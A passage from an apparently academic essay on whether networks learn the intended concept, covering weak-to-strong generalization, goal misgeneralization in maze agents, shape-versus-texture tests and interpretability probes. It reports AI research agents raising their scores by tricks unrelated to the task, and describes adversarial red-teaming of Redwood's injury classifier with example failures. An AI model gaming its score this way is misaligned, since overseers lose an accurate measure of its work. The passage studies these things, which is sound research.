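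The reply about hidden causes seems strong against the claim that a network will learn the whole chain from strawberry to button. It is much less effective against the weaker claim, because "missing a corner" is a visible property of the object, not a distant cause. Turner also hoped that a system with several slightly different aims, some of them right, would turn out well enough. This doesn't help with the look-alikes, because a classifier has to give each one a single label.

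### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a capable model copies the mistakes of a less capable one. They trained a small "teacher" model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then trained a much stronger "student" on the teacher's labels, and a copy of the student on correct labels to see how well it could do. They measured success by how much of the gap the student closed:

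share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

In one of these experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that got 56.6 per cent of the test photographs right. The student had already learned from unlabelled pictures, and the team trained only a final layer, on 40,000 photographs labelled by AlexNet. The student scored 64.2 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent when it learned from correct labels, so it recovered 41.5 per cent of the gap between AlexNet's score and 74.9 per cent. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on 22 language tasks, but students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

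The students did learn some of the teachers' habits. Their rate of agreement with a teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, so they must have repeated some of its mistakes. On the chatbot task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited data would become a copy of the teacher.

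Their most useful experiments for this question varied the kind of mistakes in the labels while keeping the number the same. On a set of science questions, some students learned from a teacher that used part of the student's own internal features, which made its mistakes easy to imitate. These students were barely more accurate than the teacher. Other students learned from a set of correct labels in which the researchers had flipped some at random, until the set was as inaccurate as the teacher's labels, and they became much more accurate than the labels they learned from. One would expect this difference from the 1,000 pictures.

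In another experiment, the team added the teacher's verdict to each question before asking for the student's answer. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A method that reinforces students' own confident answers had recovered about 0.8 on the original tasks, but recovered only 0.046 here. The verdict comes late in the causal chain, and the students learned to repeat it once it was part of the input. This is good evidence for the core of the strawberry argument.

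However, larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, at least with limited training, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human teachers, because future models will probably know a lot about how people behave and may find human mistakes easier to imitate.

### Which mistakes a student inherits

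Later theory helps to explain these results. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In the simplest case, we can split the teacher's error into a part e₁ that the student is able to represent and a part e₂ that it isn't. Let A be the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. Then:

teacher's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

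student's error = A + ‖e₁‖²

The student inherits e₁ in full and filters out e₂, so it beats the teacher whenever ‖e₂‖² is greater than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. So we can't tell from the accuracy of the labels how good the student will be.

A large neural network can fit almost any pattern of mistakes in its labels if it trains for long enough, so the length of training also matters. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied a small image-processing network (the student) that learned from a simpler one (the teacher). When data were plentiful, the student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but further training could make it worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from its error bounds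 that a strong student should avoid training too long on weak labels. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a simple network model in which, if training stops at the right time, the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's. Halving the teacher's error would then cut the student's to about a quarter. With other stopping times or more complicated targets, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

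Another approach is to remove bad labels before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each of a teacher's answers was correct, based on the teacher's internal activity, and kept only the answers that seemed most reliable. In one test on multiple-choice questions, the teacher scored 43.1 per cent. A larger student scored 73.8 per cent before training, 74.7 after training on the teacher's unfiltered labels, 80.9 on filtered labels and 81.2 on correct ones.

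The filtered labels were almost as good as correct ones, but there are two reasons for caution. The student was far better than its teacher from the start, so the labels may mostly have brought out abilities it already had. The filter was also trained on correct answers to similar questions. To get such answers in the warehouse, someone would have to be paid to examine some of the objects more carefully than the worker did.

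AI agents have made progress on the problem too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

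The agents also found ways to raise their scores that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On mathematics problems, for example, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often right. Their score was a proxy for what the researchers wanted, much as the button is a proxy for the strawberry. Unlike a classifier, the agents could run experiments to find out what raised their score.

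### Teaching a classifier what an injury is

These experiments all used tasks with an answer key, so the researchers could count the mistakes in the labels. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to teach a concept without one. It wanted a system that would continue a story without anyone getting hurt. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview with the project's leader, describes the problem as avoiding failures that no computer program can identify. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* calls the target a "difficult-to-formalize catastrophe".

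Under the working definition in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a sentence counted as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted as injuries. This wasn't a formal specification, because someone had to decide which reading was the most natural. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, the labellers needed an eight-page document of difficult cases, in which hurting a vampire counted but hurting a zombie or a skeleton didn't.

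The ordinary concept of injury leaves cases involving zombies open, and Redwood settled them with a ruling. It would therefore make no sense to object that the classifier had learned Redwood's habits about zombies instead of the true concept. Contractors, however, could misapply Redwood's rulings, so the classifier could learn their mistakes. Redwood's staff checked the contractors against a set of agreed answers, and on the training data a staff member's label overrode a contractor's.

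Two people labelled each test example. They disagreed on 0.391 per cent of ordinary story excerpts, but on 10.2 per cent of the excerpts that contractors had written to fool the classifier. The labels were therefore much less reliable near the edge of the concept, where accurate labels mattered most. The disagreement was higher perhaps partly because contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, which were the easiest way to get a low score from the classifier.

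Redwood first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts. It then paid people to find injuries that the classifier missed, added these to the training data, and repeated the process with better tools. On ordinary excerpts, the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, but it rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. With the tools, people took 26 minutes on average to find a new failure in the final classifier, up from 13 minutes for the original.

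Some of the remaining failures were clear-cut. In one that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, a gentle romantic scene leads to a sentence in which a man's knees explode and he dies instantly, followed by a stream of words like those on a spam website. The classifier put the chance that this contained an injury at 0.04 per cent. No labeller would have called it harmless, so the classifier had learned neither the concept nor the labellers' habits. It was probably relying on signs of genres that are usually non-violent, such as romance or advertising. As with the red thneebs, the labels were correct, but a classifier could match them by learning a proxy instead of the concept.

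In another failure, Jackie has to press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. The classifier may have had a reasonable concept of injury but failed to infer that the crate crushed her legs. It was a small model, with 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better, but thought people would still find failures of some kind.

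### Asking which concept was meant

If the labels fit several concepts, a learner could ask which one the designers meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates this with an old fable about a network that was supposed to detect tanks. The photographs with tanks were all taken on sunny days and those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. A person looking at them might have noticed both patterns and asked which one mattered.

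Standard methods for choosing which examples a person should label next usually look for the exact boundary of a concept the learner has already settled on. In the fable, such a method might show the user meaningless patterns of medium brightness. The user would say that these aren't tanks, and the network would conclude that only very bright pictures show tanks. Arbital suggests looking for a second concept instead, for example by blocking the one the network has learned and checking whether it can learn another from the same labels. In the original warehouse, a network that could no longer use colour might learn the shape. It could then show the worker a blue thneeb, and one answer would rule out "accept anything red".

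Correct labels on a few well-chosen examples can also help when several labellers disagree. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the pictures and each labeller's answers are the same, but the correct answers differ. The best student gives the two labellers weights of 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and the reverse in the other, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine the right weights. They also show that the number of correct labels needed depends on how many relevant differences between the labellers remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

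Asking works less well when the person who answers is the source of the mistake. If the network shows the worker a thneeb with a missing corner, the worker will accept it, as before. The strawberry system has a worse version of this problem. If it made a plastic strawberry to test whether the label means "strawberry" or "whatever fools the person", the person would press the button. If it pressed the button itself to test whether only the button matters, the result would again favour the wrong concept.

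Arbital therefore prefers questions that describe the alternatives to questions that only present an example. The network could show a close-up of the missing corner with a question about whether it matters, and the worker might answer that such objects aren't thneebs. But this requires a network that has detected the missing corner, treats it as a possible reason for a different answer, and can make the difference clear to a person. If the difference were a surface grain too fine for anyone to see, the worker might not understand the question.

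## What experiments show when shape conflicts with colour or texture

A network trained on perfectly labelled examples can still learn to sort by colour instead of shape. Researchers can find out which it uses by testing it on objects whose shape and colour match different labels, such as a blue thneeb, but the result depends a good deal on how they build the test.

### A yellow gem or a red line

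In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to navigate mazes. Each agent was a network that received a picture of the maze and chose which way to move, and it earned a reward only for reaching a yellow line. After training, the team replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red line, and the agents reliably went to the gem. If the designers had wanted the agents to seek lines, this was the failure that Cotra expects with thneebs.

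Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause. One possible explanation is that an agent receives colour directly, in the pixel values, but has to learn to detect shape. They also noticed two flaws in the original test. The software shrank each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent received it, so lines disappeared about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line.

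The researchers therefore built a simpler maze with pure colours, no dead ends and objects that stayed visible after shrinking. An agent could learn it in 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million runs. In each experiment, about 100 agents went through the same training with different random seeds, the numbers a computer uses to generate random choices, which here were the starting weights and the training mazes. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach a goal, compared with 96 for one moving at random. Competent agents stepped on an irrelevant object by accident in about 20 per cent of runs, so choosing an object 80 per cent of the time counted as a full preference for it.

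Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study, although several had no preference. But many of the agents chose the line when it was green instead of red. Someone who tested those agents only with a green line might have concluded that they had learned shape.

### What the agents detected

A colour picture consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue one. On a black background, the channels contain the following:

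| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |

An agent that finds its goal through the green channel alone can't detect the red line, so it goes to the gem and seems to prefer colour. If the choice is between the gem and a green line, the agent still uses only the green channel, but now the line looks exactly like the goal did in training, so the agent goes to the line and seems to prefer shape.

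To check this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents divided roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, probably because they used both channels. If the explanation is right, agents that preferred the green line to the red line should also have preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, and one preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the other. This is fairly good evidence for the explanation, but it leaves much of the variation unaccounted for. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about lines as well as about the green channel.

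Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. A designer who trained ten agents would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any particular behaviour that occurs in one agent out of 512.

These results make underdetermination look worse than it did in the warehouse. The experiments tested whether agents followed colour or shape, but many agents had apparently learned a third feature, "bright in the green channel". Green, yellow and white objects all qualify, so this isn't colour in the everyday sense. The same training also produced agents with different preferences. Someone who holds the data-fitting view could use these experiments to predict roughly how many agents will choose the gem, but couldn't tell from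 the training process which channel a particular agent uses. Yet there seems to be a fact about which channel it uses, and that fact explains what the agent does.

The experiment is limited evidence about other networks. Photographs rarely contain pure colours, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the simplified maze may have been too uniform for agents to learn any general notion of a line. They still expect more complex agents to differ in how they respond to colour and shape.

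### A cat with an elephant's skin

Besides shape, the best-known cue for classifying photographs is texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or brickwork. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process a picture by passing small filters over it. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Earlier work had found that a network could do well on ImageNet using only small patches of each picture, without information about how they fitted together, so texture might be enough to classify most of the photographs.

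The team made cue-conflict pictures with style transfer, a technique that uses one network to repaint a photograph with the surface of another. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. There were 16 categories, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the size of the set as 1,280 pictures, built from 160 photographs that supplied shapes and 48 that supplied textures. Let nₛ be the number of pictures for which a network gives the label that matches the shape, and nₜ the number for which it gives the label that matches the texture. Then:

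shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Suppose a network answers by shape for 240 of the 1,280 pictures, by texture for 720, and with some other label for 320. Its shape bias is 240/960, or 25 per cent, because the 320 other answers don't count towards the score.

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and 42.9 per cent for the older AlexNet. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. Its shape bias was 81 per cent. The repainting worked for the same reason as adding blue thneebs to the warehouse.

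Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that CNNs trained on pictures with conflicting shape and texture could learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. The networks' design had only a small effect on shape bias, while data augmentation, which means altering the training pictures at random, had a much larger one. Designers commonly crop photographs at random, and a small crop may contain plenty of fur but no outline of a cat. With gentler cropping and added blur, noise and colour changes, networks classified by shape most of the time. Even networks that classified by texture often contained usable information about shape.

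So a CNN's preference for texture, at least as this test measures it, depends on choices that designers might make without thinking about shape, and isn't built into CNNs.

### Could people see the textures?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the supposed textures in these pictures included colours and bits of outline, so a network that answered "chair" might have been responding to parts of a chair. The repainting also covered the background, which gave the texture a much larger area than the shape. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which might have encouraged them to think about shape.

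Experimental evidence supports the complaint about backgrounds. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) masked the texture behind the objects and found that shape-bias scores rose across 86 networks (*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*). The networks hadn't changed, so their original scores partly reflected how much of each picture the texture covered.

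Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict pictures. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. This weakens the comparison between people and networks, because people may have answered by shape partly because they couldn't identify the texture. Some shapes were also unrecognisable, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin.

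Another criticism is that the formula leaves out overall accuracy. A network that gets 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures right has a shape bias of 80 per cent, and so does one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at textures without getting better at shapes.

The usual scoring considers only a few labels and ignores the network's first choice if it isn't one of them. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for a picture with a cat's shape and a dog's fur, the scoring counts "cat" as its answer. According to Kim and colleagues, CNNs got an average of 20 per cent of the shapes and 30 per cent of the textures right with the restricted labels, but only 4 and 21 per cent when all their labels counted. Applying the shape-bias formula to these averages gives 40 per cent with the restricted labels and 16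 per cent with all of them. Counting all the labels therefore makes the networks look more biased towards texture, whereas masking the background made them look less so.

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. They define a texture as a pattern that repeats consistently in patches of different sizes, as in a honeycomb. A shape is a geometric structure that doesn't repeat. It includes distinctive details as well as the overall outline, because an iPod and a comic book are both rectangles and can't be told apart by outline alone. The test has 6,000 pictures from 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglasses, are recognisable mainly by shape, and ten, such as strawberries, mainly by texture. Each network gets one score for shape and another for texture. It scores 1 when the correct label is its first choice, 1/2 when the correct label is its second, and so on.

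People agreed much more closely about these pictures, at 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The average CNN got 46 per cent of the shapes and 63 per cent of the textures right. The new scores rose more consistently when designers used training methods meant to encourage the use of shape. This is evidence for the test only if those methods work, which the test is partly meant to establish. The team chose categories that networks could already recognise by one cue, so we may learn little from the scores about cats, which people recognise by both shape and texture.

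### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to making a network choose between cues at all. A driver obeys a police officer over a traffic light when the two conflict, but depends on traffic lights at almost every junction. Likewise, a network could follow texture in cue-conflict pictures and still depend mainly on shape in ordinary ones. They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

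retained accuracy = accuracy on altered pictures / accuracy on original pictures

A network that falls from 95 to 76 per cent, for example, retains 80 per cent.

The researchers used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To remove texture, they smoothed away fine detail with a filter that keeps edges fairly sharp. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written names instead of silhouettes.

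A ResNet-50 with basic training retained 80 per cent of its accuracy on pictures without texture and 83 per cent on pictures cut into nine shuffled pieces, but only 28 per cent with 36 pieces. With 36 pieces, people retained 76 per cent, the same network with up-to-date training 62 per cent, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, 65 per cent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture, and that better training greatly reduces their dependence on local shape. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images more on texture.

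Shuffling 36 pieces of a picture may alter more than shape. It would also break up a large pattern, like a giraffe's, and create dozens of false edges. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy may fall more under one alteration than under another because the first does more damage overall, not because the network depends more on the cue it was meant to remove. Standard measures of the damage can also mislead. Moving a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its score on two measures of preserved shape, although the object's shape hasn't changed.

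Their solution is a common scale of damage. A program describes each picture by the amounts of coarse and fine detail in different regions, then finds the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in the original photographs. J is the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them:

damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. The researchers removed texture by blurring the pictures, and disrupted shape by warping them as if they were printed on rubber. When they compared blurring and warping that did similar damage, all five of their CNNs retained less accuracy after blurring. On this test, CNNs depend more on texture than on shape, which is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

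However, the change from shuffling to warping probably explains much of the reversal, and the common scale may not be the main reason for it. Before matching the damage, Jiang and colleagues tried one strength of blurring and one of warping, and four of the five CNNs already did worse with blurring. ResNet-50, for instance, retained 64 per cent after blurring and 72 per cent after warping.

Blurring also damages outlines. Burgert and colleagues' combined measure of preserved shape was 0.66 for blurred pictures and 0.80 for pictures smoothed with an edge-preserving filter. A network may therefore fail on blurred pictures because they lose outlines as well as fur. Matching the total damage doesn't solve this, because the total doesn't show which cue was damaged. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that each alteration affects only one cue, and that their conclusions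 depend on the alterations, models and measurements they chose.

The choice of network made a larger difference than the choice of cue. Jiang and colleagues also tested five vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and can combine information from distant patches at every step. At the single strengths of blurring and warping, the transformers retained an average of about 84 per cent after either alteration, while the CNNs retained 68 per cent after blurring and 72 per cent after warping.

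### Using the whole object

A network that does well on shuffled pictures doesn't need the arrangement of the parts, but it might still be able to use the arrangement when it has to. Doshi and colleagues tested this with visual anagrams. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

Both pictures in a pair contain the same pieces, so a network that noted only which pieces were present, and ignored where they were, would give the same answer to both. It might get half of all the pictures right but never both in a pair, so the researchers scored networks by pairs. A network limited to small patches scored no better than chance, so the new edges created by joining the pieces differently don't seem to have been enough to identify the right answer.

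The 86 networks varied widely. The best were large vision transformers that had learned either from unlabelled pictures or from pictures with captions. This test doesn't require a network to prefer shape to texture, which seems right, because a person who notices a wolf's fur can also notice its shape.

Other tests remove most of an object's colour and texture. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-like Vision*, from 2025, compared 50 people with more than 1,000 models on objects drawn as broken outlines. People identified the objects accurately even from a few fragments, but most models barely beat chance. Only models trained on about 5 billion examples began to approach human performance. People also did better when the fragments ran along the outline than when they had no direction, and models that shared this tendency did better than other models. Training models to join up fragments also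 gave them a high shape bias. This is some evidence that the cue-conflict score, despite its faults, measures something that other tests of shape also measure.

*KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), an article in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, describes a study in which Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some became patches of texture with no outline, and some became many small copies of the object that filled the frame, which kept the details but destroyed the large outline. No network matched the human pattern of results across all the conditions, and networks did worse than people on the silhouettes.

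Silhouettes are flat, but thneebs are solid objects. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, from 2026, tests whether shading and internal contours help recognition equally for familiar and unfamiliar views. These cues don't help people equally for both, which suggests that people use them to work out an object's solid form. A network that they helped equally for both would probably be comparing flat pictures instead. A warehouse network could pass every silhouette test and still fail to recognise a thneeb placed upside down on the shelf.

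### Models trained with language

Models trained on pictures together with text tend to do best on these tests. In experiments by Burgert and colleagues, these models were the closest to people in how much they depended on each cue, and they were also among the best at visual anagrams. One plausible reason is that captions describe many things besides the category, so a model benefits less from a single texture that happens to predict one label. These models also usually train on far more pictures, so the text may not explain all of their advantage.

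Researchers can tell a model that takes instructions whether to classify by shape or by texture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave cue-conflict pictures to models that combine an image network with a language model. The combined models answered by shape more often than their image networks did alone. Asking them to go by texture often worked, but asking them to go by shape had less effect.

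We can't say whether such a model classifies by shape or by texture without knowing what it has been asked to do. The same is true of a person sorting buttons, who can go by shape or colour depending on what the shopkeeper wants. The warehouse designers could tell the model to ignore colour, but this works only if its answers then follow the instruction.

### Resembling the brain

Some studies now suggest that networks may be good at predicting activity in the human visual system for reasons other than recognising objects as people do. Many researchers have taken these predictions as evidence that networks and people recognise objects in a similar way, which might support the claim that a network has our concept of shape.

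In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024), Loke, Soerensen and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people as they looked at photographs, objects cut out from their backgrounds, and jumbled pictures that kept only the photographs' textures. They used the internal activity of five networks to predict the recordings. When people looked at ordinary photographs, the networks' responses to the jumbled versions predicted the recordings almost as well as their responses to the photographs. The networks predicted the recordings best when people looked at the jumbled pictures.

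*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, and notes that making networks better at recognising objects doesn't reliably make them better at predicting brain activity. Both studies weaken the inference that a network that resembles the brain uses shape as people do. But they don't show that people lack the concept of shape, since the same people could easily tell a cat from a jumble of its fur. In Loke and colleagues' experiment, people saw each picture for a tenth of a second and didn't have to identify anything, so the recordings may have missed much of what people do when they recognise a shape.

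### Who decides what counts as shape?

Each test includes a definition of shape, even if its designers never state one. The definition often explains the result.

| Test | What counts as shape | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict (Geirhos and colleagues) | What style transfer keeps of the original photograph | Older CNNs mostly follow texture |
| Shuffling (Burgert and colleagues) | What is lost when pieces of the picture move | A basic CNN depends most on local shape |
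| Warping (Jiang and colleagues) | What is lost when the picture stretches unevenly | CNNs depend more on texture |
| REFINED-BIAS (Kim and colleagues) | Geometric structure that doesn't repeat | CNNs recognise more textures than shapes |
| Visual anagrams (Doshi and colleagues) | The arrangement of a fixed set of pieces | Networks vary widely |

Someone who holds the data-fitting view can take this as support. If the verdict changes whenever researchers change the definition, perhaps there is no further fact about whether a network "really" uses shape, only specific results, such as that a certain ResNet-50 retains 28 per cent of its accuracy on pictures cut into 36 pieces and shuffled. Those results are precise and repeatable, and an engineer can use them without deciding what shape is. On this reading, the headline "CNNs are biased towards texture" and the headline that contradicts it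 are both too imprecise to be true or false.

On the opposite reading, shape is more than whatever a test measures, because otherwise the researchers' reasons for preferring one test to another would make no sense. They complain that nobody can recognise the keyboard under the elephant-skin texture, and that a measure of shape shouldn't change when a picture moves five pixels to the left. People can evidently tell that a definition of shape is poor without having a perfect one to compare it with, as they can with a bad dictionary entry for "game".

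A defender of the data-fitting view could answer that many of the complaints are about good measurement in general. This is true of the main argument of Jiang and colleagues, since an experimenter who compares two alterations should make them equally damaging, whatever the subject. But objecting to the five-pixel measure requires knowing that moving an object doesn't change its shape. Kendall's definition also implies this, so a partial definition can show that a test is bad even if it doesn't specify what makes something cat-shaped.

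The second reading seems to me a better account of what the researchers are doing, but it doesn't guarantee that every dispute between them has an answer. The everyday concept of shape probably doesn't settle whether the ragged edge of a cat's fur is local shape or texture, and part of the disagreement between Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues depends on where to draw that line. Visual anagrams leave much less room for argument. A network that classifies both arrangements as a wolf isn't using how the pieces fit together, which nearly everyone would count as part of an object's shape.

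## Can the inside of a network show which concept it uses?

All the tests of shape and texture so far compare a network's answers to different pictures. Designers can also look inside a frozen network by recording and altering every number it calculates on the way to an answer. If two rules fit all the answers so far, these numbers may show which rule better describes how the network works.

Each layer of a network passes numbers, called activations, to the next layer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how networks turn these activations into answers.

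### Two conditions for representing a concept

Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer add without it. Freiesleben uses "represents" in the sense that applies to scientific models, such as Newton's law of gravity, where the letter m represents mass. A network could therefore meet both conditions without having a concept in Boge's more demanding sense.

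The two conditions can come apart. Suppose a layer of the warehouse network has only two activations. The first, c, is 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, and the second, s, is 1 for the thneeb shape and 0 for anything else. The next layer computes a score and accepts the object if the score is above zero:

score = 4c + 0.5s − 2

| Object | c | s | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red thneeb | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | Accept |
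| Blue thneeb | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | Reject |
| Red cube | 1 | 0 | 2 | Accept |
| Blue cube | 0 | 0 | −2 | Reject |

The activation s meets the first condition perfectly, since it is active for every thneeb and nothing else. But changing s moves the score by only half a point and never changes the answer, whereas changing c always does. The network therefore classifies by colour, although many researchers would say that it represents shape, meaning that it contains the information.

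### Reading shape with a probe

Real networks have thousands of activations in a layer, and nobody knows in advance which of them carry information about shape. Researchers look for that information with a small classifier called a probe. They freeze the network, run labelled pictures through it and record the activations at one layer. They then train the probe to predict the labels from those activations alone, and test it on new pictures. The probe is usually linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the activations. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers might call the shape direction if the labels were for shape.

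In 2020 Hermann and colleagues studied two networks that mostly classified pictures by texture. They showed the networks cue-conflict pictures from 16 categories, and trained one set of probes to identify the shape and another to identify the texture. Random guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time.

| Network | Network's own answer matches the shape | Probe identifies the shape | Probe identifies the texture |
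|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.3% | 66.2% | 80.9% |

The probes read the activations at the end of the convolutional layers, which apply the small filters. Probes that read activations closer to the output identified the shape less accurately, so the last stages of these networks seem to discard information about shape. The comparison favors the probes slightly, because they trained on cue-conflict pictures and the networks trained only on ordinary photographs, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much. Someone who looked only at the networks' answers could have wrongly concluded that the networks detected almost nothing about the shapes of objects.

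### Changing the activations

A probe tests only Freiesleben's first condition. To test the second, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the network's answer changes.

One technique, testing with concept activation vectors, starts from a linear probe. The probe's boundary separates the activations for thneeb shapes from those for other shapes, and the concept vector v points straight across it. Researchers add a multiple of v to the activations h for some picture:

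h′ = h + αv

They then run the remaining layers on h′ and compare the new answer with the old one. If a step in the shape direction makes "thneeb" more likely for many different pictures, shape influences the answer. Freiesleben reports that this technique showed that one network relied on red, yellow and blue to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women.

Researchers can also copy some of the activations from one picture into the calculation for another. In the small network above, we can process a red thneeb but replace its s with the value from a cube. The score falls from 2.5 to 2, and the network still accepts the object. A network that classified by shape would reject it. Replacing c with the value from a blue object lowers the score to −1.5, and the network rejects the object.

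### The probe has the same problem as the network

The central difficulty is that a probe for shape is itself a classifier trained on labelled examples. Suppose we train one on the original warehouse photographs, which show only red thneebs and blue objects of other shapes. The activations (c, s) are (1, 1) for every thneeb and (0, 0) for everything else. A probe that keeps its boundary as far as possible from both groups will give c and s equal weight and classify an object as thneeb-shaped when c + s is greater than 1. For a blue thneeb, the sum is exactly 1, so it lies on the boundary and the probe can't classify it.

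Freiesleben gives a similar example. If basketballs are the only orange objects among the pictures used to find a "basketball" vector, the vector may stand for orange instead.

The designers can fix the probe by adding blue thneebs and red cubes, after which it will rely on s alone. But to choose those pictures, they must already know what they mean by the shape, and they could have used the same pictures to test how the network classifies them. The probe also can't rule out a cue that nobody thought to vary, such as the invisible grain on the surface of every thneeb. Freiesleben notes that concept vectors can't reveal concepts that people don't have, because someone has to supply examples of each concept.

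### Can any network be read as following any rule?

Another worry is that a powerful enough probe could work out the shape by itself, from activations that the network doesn't use to identify shape. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about a method that also uses interventions.

The method, called causal abstraction, compares a network with an algorithm it may follow. Researchers use a reversible function φ to translate the network's activations h into variables φ(h) that match the steps of the algorithm. They replace one variable with its value from another input, translate back with φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network. They then check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

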